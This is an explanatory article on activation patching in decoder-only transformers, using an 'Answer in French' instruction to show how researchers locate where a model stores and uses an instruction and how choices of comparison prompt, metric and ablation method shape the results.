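# Activation patching to locate where a transformer stores and uses an instruction

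## How an instruction travels through a transformer, and what patching does

Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, is a technique for finding which internal states of a neural network cause its output. An experimenter runs a language model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. If the two prompts differ only in an instruction, such as "Answer in French", the measurements can show which parts of the model carry the instruction's effect, and at what stage between prompt and reply.

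The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which produce text one piece at a time from left to right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard architecture, used in OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, although OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

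A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in how they split text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes, for example, that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Assuming for simplicity that each word and the full stop make one token each, the prompt "Answer in French. The opposite of hot is" has nine positions. Positions 1 to 4 are the instruction span. The model predicts the first token of its answer from the last position, position 9, which holds the word "is". A competent model should continue this instructed prompt with "froid". Removing the first sentence gives the uninstructed prompt, "The opposite of hot is", which the model should continue with "cold".

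Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small and 96 in GPT-3, and every layer computes something and adds the result to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. There is one stream per token position. With $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, the update that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out is

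$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}) + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l})$$

where $x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}$ is the stream once the attention term has gone in. Because layers only add, whatever a layer has written into the stream persists until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

The term FFN is the feed-forward block (many papers say MLP, for multilayer perceptron). It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the vector's original size. The block works on one position at a time, so it can transform what is already at "is" but cannot bring in anything from "French".

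After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. As *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, the next token can come only from the vector at the last position, so an instruction must change that vector by the end of the final layer to affect the first word of the answer. A convenient measure of this effect is the logit difference, $\mathrm{logit}(\text{froid}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{cold})$, which is positive when the model scores the answer that follows the instruction higher and negative when it scores the ordinary English answer higher.

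### Attention is the only way across

The remaining term, Attn, is the sum of several attention heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position $i$, and a key and a value from the vector at every position up to and including $i$. It compares the query with each key, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted values to the stream at $i$:

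$$\mathrm{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{l-1} W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{(x_i^{l-1} W_Q)\cdot(x_j^{l-1} W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The four $W$ matrices are learned, and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Loosely, the match between query and key determines where the head copies from, and the value is what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, and an instruction can act through either. A head at "is" might copy information about French directly from the position of "French". Or information about French already at "is" might change the query there, so that the head takes something different from "hot".

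The sum runs only over $j \le i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, gives each position access only to itself and earlier positions. Feed-forward blocks act within a single position, so an instruction can reach the answer only through attention. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case of a transformer with no layers, which can predict only from the current token. After "is", it would make the same prediction whatever came before. Because only attention moves information between positions, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) confines its analysis of a one-layer model to the final token from the attention layer onwards.

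With causal attention, the states on the instruction span cannot depend on the question that comes after it. At each layer, positions 1 to 4 hold the same vectors whether "Answer in French." is followed by "The opposite of hot is" or by a request for a poem. The model can combine "French" with "hot" only at "hot" or later positions. If the instruction comes after the question, the question's positions contain no information about it.

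A head in layer 10 reads a vector for "French" that nine layers have already processed, whereas a head in layer 1 reads only the word's embedding. Information can also move in steps, so a head in layer 6 might copy it from "French" to "hot", and a head in layer 15 might then copy it from "hot" to "is". There may be dozens of such relays in parallel. After the last layer in which a head copies information out of the instruction span, the model still updates the vectors there, but those updates cannot affect the answer.

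This describes only the first token of the reply. To produce the second, the model appends the first, "froid", to the text and runs again. It could then continue in French because of that word as much as because of the instruction, which is a good reason to measure at the last position of the prompt.

### Three runs and one replacement

Patching tests which of the architecture's possible routes the model depends on. The procedure needs two prompts and three runs. In the source run, the model processes the instructed prompt and the experimenter saves its activations, which are internal vectors such as the residual stream at some layer and position or the output of a single head. In the target run, the model processes the uninstructed prompt and the experimenter records the output. In the patched run, the model processes the uninstructed prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation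 at one chosen place with the one saved from the source run. Everything downstream is then computed from the altered value. Many papers, including *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), call the two prompts clean and corrupted.

Ferrando and colleagues write the replacement with the do-operator, the notation that causal inference uses for setting a variable by force. Let $p^+$ be the instructed prompt, $p^-$ the uninstructed one, $c$ the chosen component, $c(p)$ its activation on prompt $p$, and $Y$ the logit difference. The patched run yields

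$$Y\big(p^- \mid \mathrm{do}(c = c(p^+))\big)$$

Now some numbers, all of them invented. Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the instructed prompt and −4 on the uninstructed one, in a model of 32 layers. The experimenter patches the residual stream at "is" after layer 20. In the patched run layers 1 to 20 process "The opposite of hot is" as usual. Then the vector at "is" gives way to its counterpart from the run that had the instruction, and layers 21 to 32 continue with a mixture, in which "is" bears the traces of "Answer in French" while "The", "opposite", "of" and "hot" do not. Suppose the logit difference comes out at +2. The patch has moved it by 6 out of a possible 8, and "froid" now outranks "cold". Zhang and Nanda express such results as a fraction,

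$$\frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{target}}}{Y_{\text{source}} - Y_{\text{target}}} = \frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = 0.75$$

so that 0 means no change from the target run and 1 means that the patch brought back the whole effect.

The score is 0.75 rather than 1 because heads in layers 21 to 32 of the source run could still read from the instruction span, or from a "hot" that had already taken up information from it, and neither is available in the patched run. A partial score doesn't necessarily mean that the patch transmitted any French. With logit differences of +4 and −4, a patch that only destroyed the model's preference between the two words would give a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.5.

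We also can't tell from a high score what information the patch carried. By layer 20, the vector at "is" might contain something like "the answer should be in French", or just the word "froid". Patching the same vector into "The opposite of big is" would help distinguish these cases, because the model should output "petit" if the vector contains the instruction and "froid" if it contains the word.

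An experimenter normally repeats the patch over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts to map where it works. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) does this with the language model OLMo-2-13B, using sentences like "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". The experiment patched the activation from that sentence into one about an actor. The patch worked at the noun's position in early layers and at the final token in late layers. The task involves no instruction, but it similarly requires the model to carry information from early in the prompt to the end, and the result is what one would expect from the causal mask.

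### Total effect and indirect effect

The arithmetic above predates language models. It comes from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. The definitions in use go back to Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013; first published in 2001), which discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug's total effect is the difference in recovery between treating and not treating. To get the indirect effect, the part that runs through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug while giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. Any change in recovery is then due only to that aspirin.

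Replace the drug with the instruction and the aspirin with a component of the model, and this is the patched run. The total effect of "Answer in French" in the invented example is

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(p^+) - Y(p^-) = 4 - (-4) = 8$$

and the indirect effect through the component $c$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}_c = Y\big(p^- \mid \mathrm{do}(c = c(p^+))\big) - Y(p^-) = 2 - (-4) = 6.$$

The model runs without the instruction, but one of its components takes the value it had in the run with the instruction. Patching in the opposite direction, from the uninstructed run into the instructed one, removes the instruction's effect instead of restoring it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two directions can give different numbers for the size of the effect.

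Pearl's quantity is hard to measure in human patients because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. A language model can be observed in both conditions, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* when they brought the method to transformers. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit them with popularising causal work in the field.

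Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. After the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it had taken for "man". They applied the same idea to attention weights, using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and found that in GPT-2 small intervening on just 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. Evidence that a few components can account for most of an effect is a large part of why localisation looked feasible, but this result concerns pronouns and professions, and whether it holds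 for instructions has to be tested separately.

They also measured the direct effect, which is the effect of changing the input while the mediator keeps its old value. In the French example, that would mean giving the instruction while holding $c$ at its activation from the run without the instruction. In their data, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect. They called this surprising, since a transformer is nonlinear and the definitions don't require the two to add up to the total.

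### Storing an instruction and using it

A state stores an instruction if it carries information about it. The model uses that state if changing it changes the output in the way that changing the instruction would. A state can store an instruction without being used. For example, the vector at the word "French" after the final layer very probably still differs from the one "German" would have left there, and a simple classifier could presumably tell them apart. But no attention head comes after the final layer, so this vector doesn't affect the answer, and overwriting it with any other vector would leave the logit difference at exactly +4.

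Much of the evidence on what language models represent comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. A probe that predicts the instruction from an activation shows that the activation contains information about the instruction. But the probe was trained to extract that information, so its success doesn't show that any later layer of the model uses it. An attention weight on the instruction shows how strongly a head weights that position, but not how large the copied vector is, whether it has anything to do with the instruction, or whether later layers respond to it.

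Experiments have found a gap between the two notions. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in one condition, when a model picked the wrong candidate as its answer, a linear probe on the final-layer residual stream still recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a more direct test. It breaks activations into features with a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set), then ranks the features separately by how much a probe relies on them and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Ablating the features that both rankings picked out flipped the model's output substantially more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

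*PRISM* (2026) defines the task of recovering all of a prompt's instructions from activations recorded while the model writes its reply, without access to the prompt. Success would be good evidence that the activations store the instructions, but weak evidence that the model uses them there. For example, a model partway through a French sentence has activations that reveal the language, whether or not those activations cause it to keep writing in French.

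To show that a model uses a property it stores, researchers have to intervene. One way is to delete the property. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts how Elazar and colleagues, in 2021, projected a property out of a representation and measured how behaviour changed, with the removal of the same number of random directions as a control. Patching instead replaces an activation with the value it takes under another prompt, so it can show whether the output moves in the particular direction the instruction would have moved it.

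A successful patch therefore shows, at least for the two prompts tested, both that the state carried the difference between them and that the rest of the model responded to it. A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the state may still encode the instruction. The final-layer vector at "French", for example, fails every patching test and may well encode the instruction perfectly. Lincroft and colleagues' claim that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere in such cases is too strong.

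## Choosing the comparison prompt and the measure

A patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two runs. If both prompts contain the same information, a component that deals only with that information will score near zero, however much the model relies on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that deal with the language of the prompt. Likewise, the components that an experiment on "Answer in French" can find depend on what replaces those words in the uninstructed prompt.

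### Five versions of "without the instruction"

There are at least five candidates. The table assumes, as before, that each word and each full stop is one token.

| Comparison | Text before "The opposite of hot is" | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | cold |
| Filler | one meaningless token | cold |
| Neutral text | "Birds sing loudly." | cold |
| Different instruction | "Answer in German." | kalt |
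| Opposite instruction | "Avoid any French." | cold |

Deletion is closest to the everyday meaning of "without the instruction", and it measures the effect of adding the whole sentence. But it changes more than the requested language. The prompt shrinks from nine tokens to five, every word of the question moves four positions earlier, and the model has no instruction to follow. Patching will therefore identify heads that respond to any preceding sentence as well as heads that respond to French. Chat templates also wrap each message in special markers, so deleting an instruction that fills the system message may delete its markers too, and some templates then insert a default message.

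Replacing the instruction with a single filler token gives the experimenter a position to paste a vector into. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to test whether the state at the end of an instruction is enough to make the model perform the task. The two prompts still differ in length, though, so the question still shifts, here by three positions. A stray token before a question is also unusual text, which may account for part of any difference from the instructed run.

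Replacing the instruction with neutral text of equal length keeps every word of the question in the same position. It isolates the effect of this instruction from that of having any sentence there, but it removes both the mention of French and the task itself. A component that only detects commands would therefore pass the test, as would one that only registers French as a topic. "She teaches French." is a useful second comparison because it has the right length and includes the word "French" but gives no command. The choice of neutral text may matter less than these problems suggest. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tried three kinds, matched to their instructions in length and probability, and the top-ranked attention heads hardly changed.

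With "Answer in German." both prompts contain a command to reply in a foreign language, and only the language differs. This contrast is suited to finding where the model represents *which* language to use. However, components that represent "reply in a foreign language" have nearly the same activations in both runs, so patching does not reveal them. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", a pair that would not reveal a component representing that the answer is a country. Bigoulaeva and colleagues build pairs of this type by asking for the comparative of an adjective in one prompt and its antonym in the other. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, change only a keyword.

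The opposite instruction is also a command that mentions French, but it forbids French instead of requesting it. If a patch from the instructed run still restores "froid", the mention of French alone can't explain it. The expected answer is "cold", as with neutral text, but the model may now be actively suppressing French. The logit difference could then start below −4, and the total effect would reflect both instructions. The model may also follow a prohibition less reliably than a request.

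*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison prompt can matter. The original prompts contained the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples and a number for which the answer was "dog". Two comparison prompts changed the answer to "cat". One changed the number so that the condition was false, and the other kept the condition true but swapped the two words in the rule. They patched the last position in Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. At layers 20 to 22, activations from the prompt with the changed number flipped the answer almost every time, while those from the prompt with the swapped rule never did. From layer 23 onwards, activations from the swapped-rule prompt flipped it in 99% of cases. An experimenter who had used only the swapped rule would have found no effect at layers 20 to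 22, even though the last position there already determined which branch of the rule the model took.

### Aligning the tokens

Patching at a particular token requires knowing which positions correspond between the two runs. This is simple if the prompts have the same number of tokens and differ only inside the instruction span, because each token then corresponds to the one at the same position in the other prompt, such as "French" to "German". Pola and Balasubramanian required this alignment in their datasets to automate the patching. Alignment has to be checked for each tokenizer, since a language name that is one token in one model can be two in another.

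Deleting the instruction shifts the tokens after it, so the two prompts no longer line up. Position 3 is "French" in the instructed prompt and "of" in the uninstructed one. Matching from the end pairs "hot" with "hot" and "is" with "is", so patches on the question still work, including those at the last position. The instruction tokens have no counterpart in the uninstructed prompt, but an experimenter can paste one of their vectors into a filler token, or patch head outputs at the last position, which exists in a prompt of any length. Matching from the end can also carry over position information. GPT-2, for example, adds a position vector to every token's embedding, so patching the state at "is" brings traces of position 9 into a prompt with only five tokens.

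*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score replies), instead cuts the source activations to the length of the target and copies them position by position from the start. Its documentation recommends this for pairs that share a prompt and differ in the reply. In the French example, this would copy the activations at "Answer" to the position of "The". If the instruction came after the question, the shared beginning would line up, but the causal mask makes the activations there identical in both runs, so copying them would have no effect.

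### Checking that the instruction works

Before patching, an experimenter has to show that the model obeys the instruction and behaves differently without it. The total effect of "Answer in French" is close to zero if the model ignores it or would have answered in French anyway, as it probably would if the question were "Le contraire de chaud est". In either case, the patching scores would be noise.

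Thavarasa and Sukumar decided in advance to analyse a model in a given language only if it answered at least 85% of the basic prompts correctly. They also discarded every item for which the model got any of the comparison prompts wrong. Davidson and colleagues computed average activations only from prompts that the model answered correctly. To separate following an instruction from answering correctly, Bigoulaeva and colleagues record whether the answer is of the right type as well as whether it is exactly right, so a model told to count objects and reply with a digit gets credit for a wrong digit. Most of their models gave the right type of answer more than 50% of the time on most tasks. That is a rather low threshold, because averages over such a set could include many prompts on which the model did not follow the instruction.

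Filtering has a cost too. It restricts any conclusion to prompts on which the instruction succeeds.

### Zhang and Nanda's comparison of methods

Early patching studies often corrupted the prompt with random noise instead of writing a second prompt. Meng and colleagues did this in their 2022 study of how GPT models recall facts. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches, as well as different measures and the effect of patching several layers at once. They used GPT-2 and GPT-J models with up to 6 billion parameters. None of their tasks involved following an instruction, and they always patched from the clean run into the corrupted one.

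Gaussian noising adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. Token replacement swaps the key tokens for similar ones, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". To study factual recall, Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the patching effect had a clear peak around layer 16, a pattern that had been used as evidence that middle layers retrieve facts at that token. With replacement, the peak almost disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. But on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four, and on multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same result.

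Zhang and Nanda then turned to a task for which earlier work had mapped the attention heads in GPT-2 small. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Under each measure, noise and replacement picked out different sets of heads. With noise, two of the three measures marked as harmful a head that the earlier work had found helpful. Noise had apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information. On intact prompts, the heads that copy the name into the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacement preserved this pattern with the names' roles exchanged, whereas noise left 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. When they restored the heads that steer these name-copying heads, the logit difference recovered completely after replacement (1.04) but only by about half after noise (0.49).

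In a third task, the model completes a year with a later one. The paper calls the results from noise and replacement on this task mostly disjoint, which seems overstated for the logit difference. On that measure, three of the five helpful heads coincided, although noise also flagged three harmful heads that replacement did not.

The choice of measure mattered about as much as the choice of corruption. On the facts task with replacement, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by the probability of the right answer, but 1.22 times when measured by the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the measure determined which tokens appeared more important. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the name task, replacement had already reduced the right name's average probability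 to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One known harmful head scored −0.022, just short of the cut-off of about −0.027. The logit difference has no such floor, and using it revealed the head.

Lastly, they tested sliding windows, where one patch restores several adjacent layers. In the original setting, which used noise to corrupt the prompt and probability as the measure, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects of patching the same layers one at a time. Layers in a window can act jointly, so a window's score applies only to the window as a whole and can make a weak single-layer peak look strong.

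Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing tokens, measuring the logit difference, and patching single layers first. Most of this advice has lasted. Heimersheim and Nanda note that few researchers still use Gaussian noise, partly because the model can still answer correctly when the noise is slightly weaker. They still trust the logit difference most, but advise computing several measures and checking the individual answers behind it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reject a single correct method. They compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. They think the choice of replacement partly defines the task under study. This seems right for instructions, since a comparison with German and a comparison with no instruction both use token replacement but test different things.

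### What the measures measure

The logit difference between "froid" and "cold" equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because softmax divides both words' exponentiated logits by the same total. The difference therefore stays the same if both logits rise equally or if only other words' logits change. If there are several wrong answers, such as the words for "cold" in English, German and Spanish, the experimenter can subtract their average logit from the correct answer's logit, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does with nine alternative confidence levels.

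Normalized recovery is the fraction of the gap between the target and source runs that the patch closes, such as the 0.75 in the earlier example. It makes prompts comparable but becomes unstable when the instruction barely changes the output. If the gap, which is the denominator, is only 0.2, a meaningless shift of 0.1 counts as 50% recovery. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) therefore drops pairs with small denominators, leaving 229 of 256 pairs in one task.

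The flip rate is the share of items whose top answer after the patch is the source prompt's answer:

$$\mathrm{FlipRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_y\, p\big(y \mid \text{patched}^{(n)}\big) = y^{(n)}_{\text{source}}\right].$$

The flip rate is easy to read and close to what a user would notice, but it counts only changes that push the logit difference past zero. If a patch moves every item's logit difference from −4 to −0.5, and full recovery would be +4, recovery is 0.44 but the flip rate is zero, even though also patching another component with a similar effect might flip the predictions. For this kind of reason, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) prefers the proportional change in logit difference to the share of predictions flipped.

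Reciprocal rank is one divided by the answer's place in the model's ranking of all tokens. "Froid" scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.1 in tenth. A rise from second to first place therefore counts about five times as much as a rise from the bottom of the vocabulary to tenth, regardless of how much the logits changed. Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely on reciprocal rank because a patch with a large vector may raise the logits of all tokens. Their other measure is the change in the right answer's logit between runs. They also call this a logit difference, although it doesn't subtract a second answer's logit. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) normalizes the right answer's logit alone, so the same caution about patches that raise all logits applies.

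Thavarasa and Sukumar compare only the two candidate answers, but they add a minimum-probability gate, counting a flip only if the two answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30. Without the gate, a patch that wrecks the output can be counted as a success. The following invented example, with a three-token vocabulary, shows how.

| Logit of | Source run | Target run | Patched run |
|---|---|---|---|
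| froid | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| cold | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| the | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The patch raises the logit difference from −4 to +1, a recovery of 5/8, or 0.63, so the French answer "froid" now scores higher than "cold". But the patch also cuts the probability of "froid" from 1.8% to 0.25%, and the model would output "the". The reciprocal rank of "froid" stays at 0.5, and the two candidates' combined probability is 0.34%, far below the gate. The logit difference is misleading here because the patch removed the preference for "cold" without making "froid" more likely.

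Reporting the two answers separately exposes such cases. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives the logit difference alongside the log-probability of each answer. Other studies use logits and probabilities for different purposes. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses logits to find components that demote an answer, and probabilities to tell whether a change is specific to the answers being compared. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) computes recovery from logits, because they vary more smoothly across patches, and uses probabilities only to describe the output layer. A gate also treats cases near its cutoff arbitrarily, and its result depends on the list of candidate answers. A model that answered "Froid" with a capital letter would fail a gate that counted only "froid" and "cold".

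### When the answer is longer than one token

All of these measures depend on one token. That works when the reply begins with "froid", but a model that obeys "Answer in French" could also begin "Le contraire de chaud est froid", which a score based on "froid" and "cold" would miss. The first token may also be ambiguous, because replies in both languages can begin with a name, a number or a quotation mark. For instructions like "use three sentences" or "end with a question", the first token may not show whether the model obeys. Wong and colleagues cite evidence from multiple-choice questions that the option with the most probable first token often differs from the one the model chooses in a full reply.

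One remedy is to let the model write the whole reply and then check whether it follows the instruction. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) does this with replies of up to 4,096 tokens and measures the share of cases in which a patch restores the original outcome. It patches only while the model processes the prompt, because inserting the stored activations again at each new token would contaminate the rest of the reply. Because the outcome is binary, this measure misses partial effects, as a flip rate does. Also, once a patch has changed the first word, the rest of the reply may change because the model is continuing its own text.

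A less drastic option is to compare two complete answers fixed in advance, $y$ in French and $y'$ in English, by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens:

$$M = \sum_k \log p(y_k \mid \text{prompt}, y_{<k}) - \sum_k \log p(y'_k \mid \text{prompt}, y'_{<k}).$$

Thavarasa and Sukumar reran their main experiment with answers of several tokens, computing the margin over the whole sequence, and found the same layers. These answers were only two-word phrases or single words split into tokens. With a full sentence, most terms in the margin would measure how well the model continues French it has already been given, and a longer answer would tend to score lower because it has more terms.

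## Zero, mean and resample ablation

An experimenter can replace an activation with its value from the comparison prompt, with zeros, or with its average over many prompts. Researchers call these replacements ablations when the aim is to remove a component's contribution. Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different things, and the same attention head can look essential under one and irrelevant under another.

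Suppose the model runs on the instructed prompt $p^+$ and the experimenter replaces the activation of component $c$ with some value $\hat c$. The measured effect is the resulting drop in the logit difference $Y$:

$$\Delta = Y(p^+) - Y\big(p^+ \mid \mathrm{do}(c = \hat c)\big)$$

The three replacement values are

$$\hat c_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad \hat c_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c(p_n), \qquad \hat c_{\text{resample}} = c(p')$$

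where $p_1,\dots,p_N$ make up the reference set and $p'$ is a single other prompt.

Zero ablation removes everything the component writes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation removes only what differs from the component's average over the reference set. Resample ablation removes whatever distinguishes $p^+$ from $p'$. If $p'$ is the uninstructed version of the same prompt, the component loses the instruction's influence but keeps what it carries about the question. If $p'$ is a random prompt with a different question, the component loses both.

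Suppose that at the last position, one head adds 3 units to the logit difference between "froid" and "cold" when the prompt contains "Answer in French", and 1 unit when it doesn't. Over a set of prompts, half of them with the instruction, it adds 2 units on average. Suppose also that the rest of the model simply adds up such contributions.

| Replacement value | The head now adds | Measured effect |
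|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 |
| Mean over the mixed set | 2 | 1 |
| Value from the uninstructed prompt | 1 | 2 |
| Mean over instructed prompts only | 3 | 0 |

The instruction changes the head's contribution by 2 units, and resampling from the uninstructed prompt gives an effect of exactly 2. Zero ablation gives 3 because it also removes the unit that the head adds regardless of the instruction. Mean ablation gives 1 because the average contains half of the instruction's signal. If a share $q$ of the reference set contains the instruction, the average is $1 + 2q$ and the measured effect is $3 - (1 + 2q) = 2(1 - q)$. At $q = 1$ the head still adds its full 3 units after the ablation, so a head that carries the instruction appears to do nothing.

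### Choosing the reference set

The mistake in the last row of the table is easy to make. Mean ablation usually averages over the dataset for the task under study, and in a study of one instruction, every prompt in that dataset may contain the instruction. The mean would then keep the instruction's signal. Work on function vectors deliberately averages over instructed prompts for this reason.

A mean removes what varies within the reference set and preserves what stays constant, so the set should vary only in the property whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. To remove "Answer in French" completely, the set should contain only uninstructed prompts, which gives $q = 0$ and an effect of 2 in the invented case. A set with equal numbers of prompts asking for French, German and Spanish would remove most of the information about which language to use but keep the request for a foreign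 language. If the questions vary too, the mean also averages "hot" with the other words whose opposites the prompts ask for. A head that passes on both the instruction and the question would then appear more important for the instruction than it is.

The average should also be separate for each token position, because a head's output on the word "French" has little in common with its output on the final "is". The prompts in the set must therefore line up token by token, as in the previous section.

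### How much the choice changes a result

Miller and colleagues measured how much such choices can change a published result. They used the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022 for the name task, the sentence about John and Mary. A circuit is a small set of components that supposedly performs a task. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and compute the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains. Wang and colleagues used means over sentences with three different names, computed at each position from about seven examples per sentence template, and found that 87% remained.

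Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other replacement values, ablating either whole components or single connections, at all positions or only at those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%, where the ablated model prefers the wrong name. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Scores rose steadily with the number of prompts in the reference set. An average over a few prompts still contains information about their particular names, and it contains less as the set grows. Resampling is like taking the mean over a single prompt, so it keeps the most information about the names, which would explain its lower scores.

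Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its correct circuit was known. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information and the model fails, so the connection appears necessary. It appears unnecessary under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy. Three automatic search methods that used resampling had seemed to miss part of the circuit, but only because they were scored against a circuit defined by zero ablation. When the researchers instead scored them against the circuit that resampling requires, and made all three methods work on connections, each recovered it perfectly.

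Zero and resample ablation could disagree in the same way about an instruction. Suppose a head signals only that the prompt begins with a command. Resampling between the French and German instructions would miss this head because both are commands, while zero ablation might show that the model can't follow either instruction without it.

The result of resample ablation also depends on which single prompt supplies the replacement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the name task. When the replacement came from a sentence with three new names, one of the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect that a name has occurred before, ranked second. When it came from a sentence that swapped the two names, none of the four ranked in the top 26. The swapped sentence still repeats a name, so patching these heads presumably changed their activations less.

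### States that no prompt produces

The worked case so far assumes that the rest of the model just adds up contributions. Real layers are nonlinear, and a replacement value can make them behave in ways they never do on ordinary text.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. If a head's output always contains some constant part, later layers have learned to work with that part present, and setting the output to zero gives them an input unlike any in training. Li and Janson (2024) point out an exception in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. A model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, can learn to treat zero as an absence of information. But dropout also encourages the model to spread its computations over redundant components, which makes them harder to locate.

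Averages can be just as unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) gives the example of a small network whose internal state consists of four numbers. Three hidden units take this state as input, and each outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network assigns the input to class A if their outputs add up to more than zero. The states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) both belong to class A, with scores of 0.25 and 0.5, but their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), has a score of 0. The first unit responds to one of the states and the second unit to the other, and the average is too weak to activate either. If a model represented "Answer in French" and "Reply in French" in two such ways, a mean over both could fail to work as an instruction. So the mean over a reference set of instructed prompts usually preserves the instruction,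 but this isn't guaranteed because the network is nonlinear.

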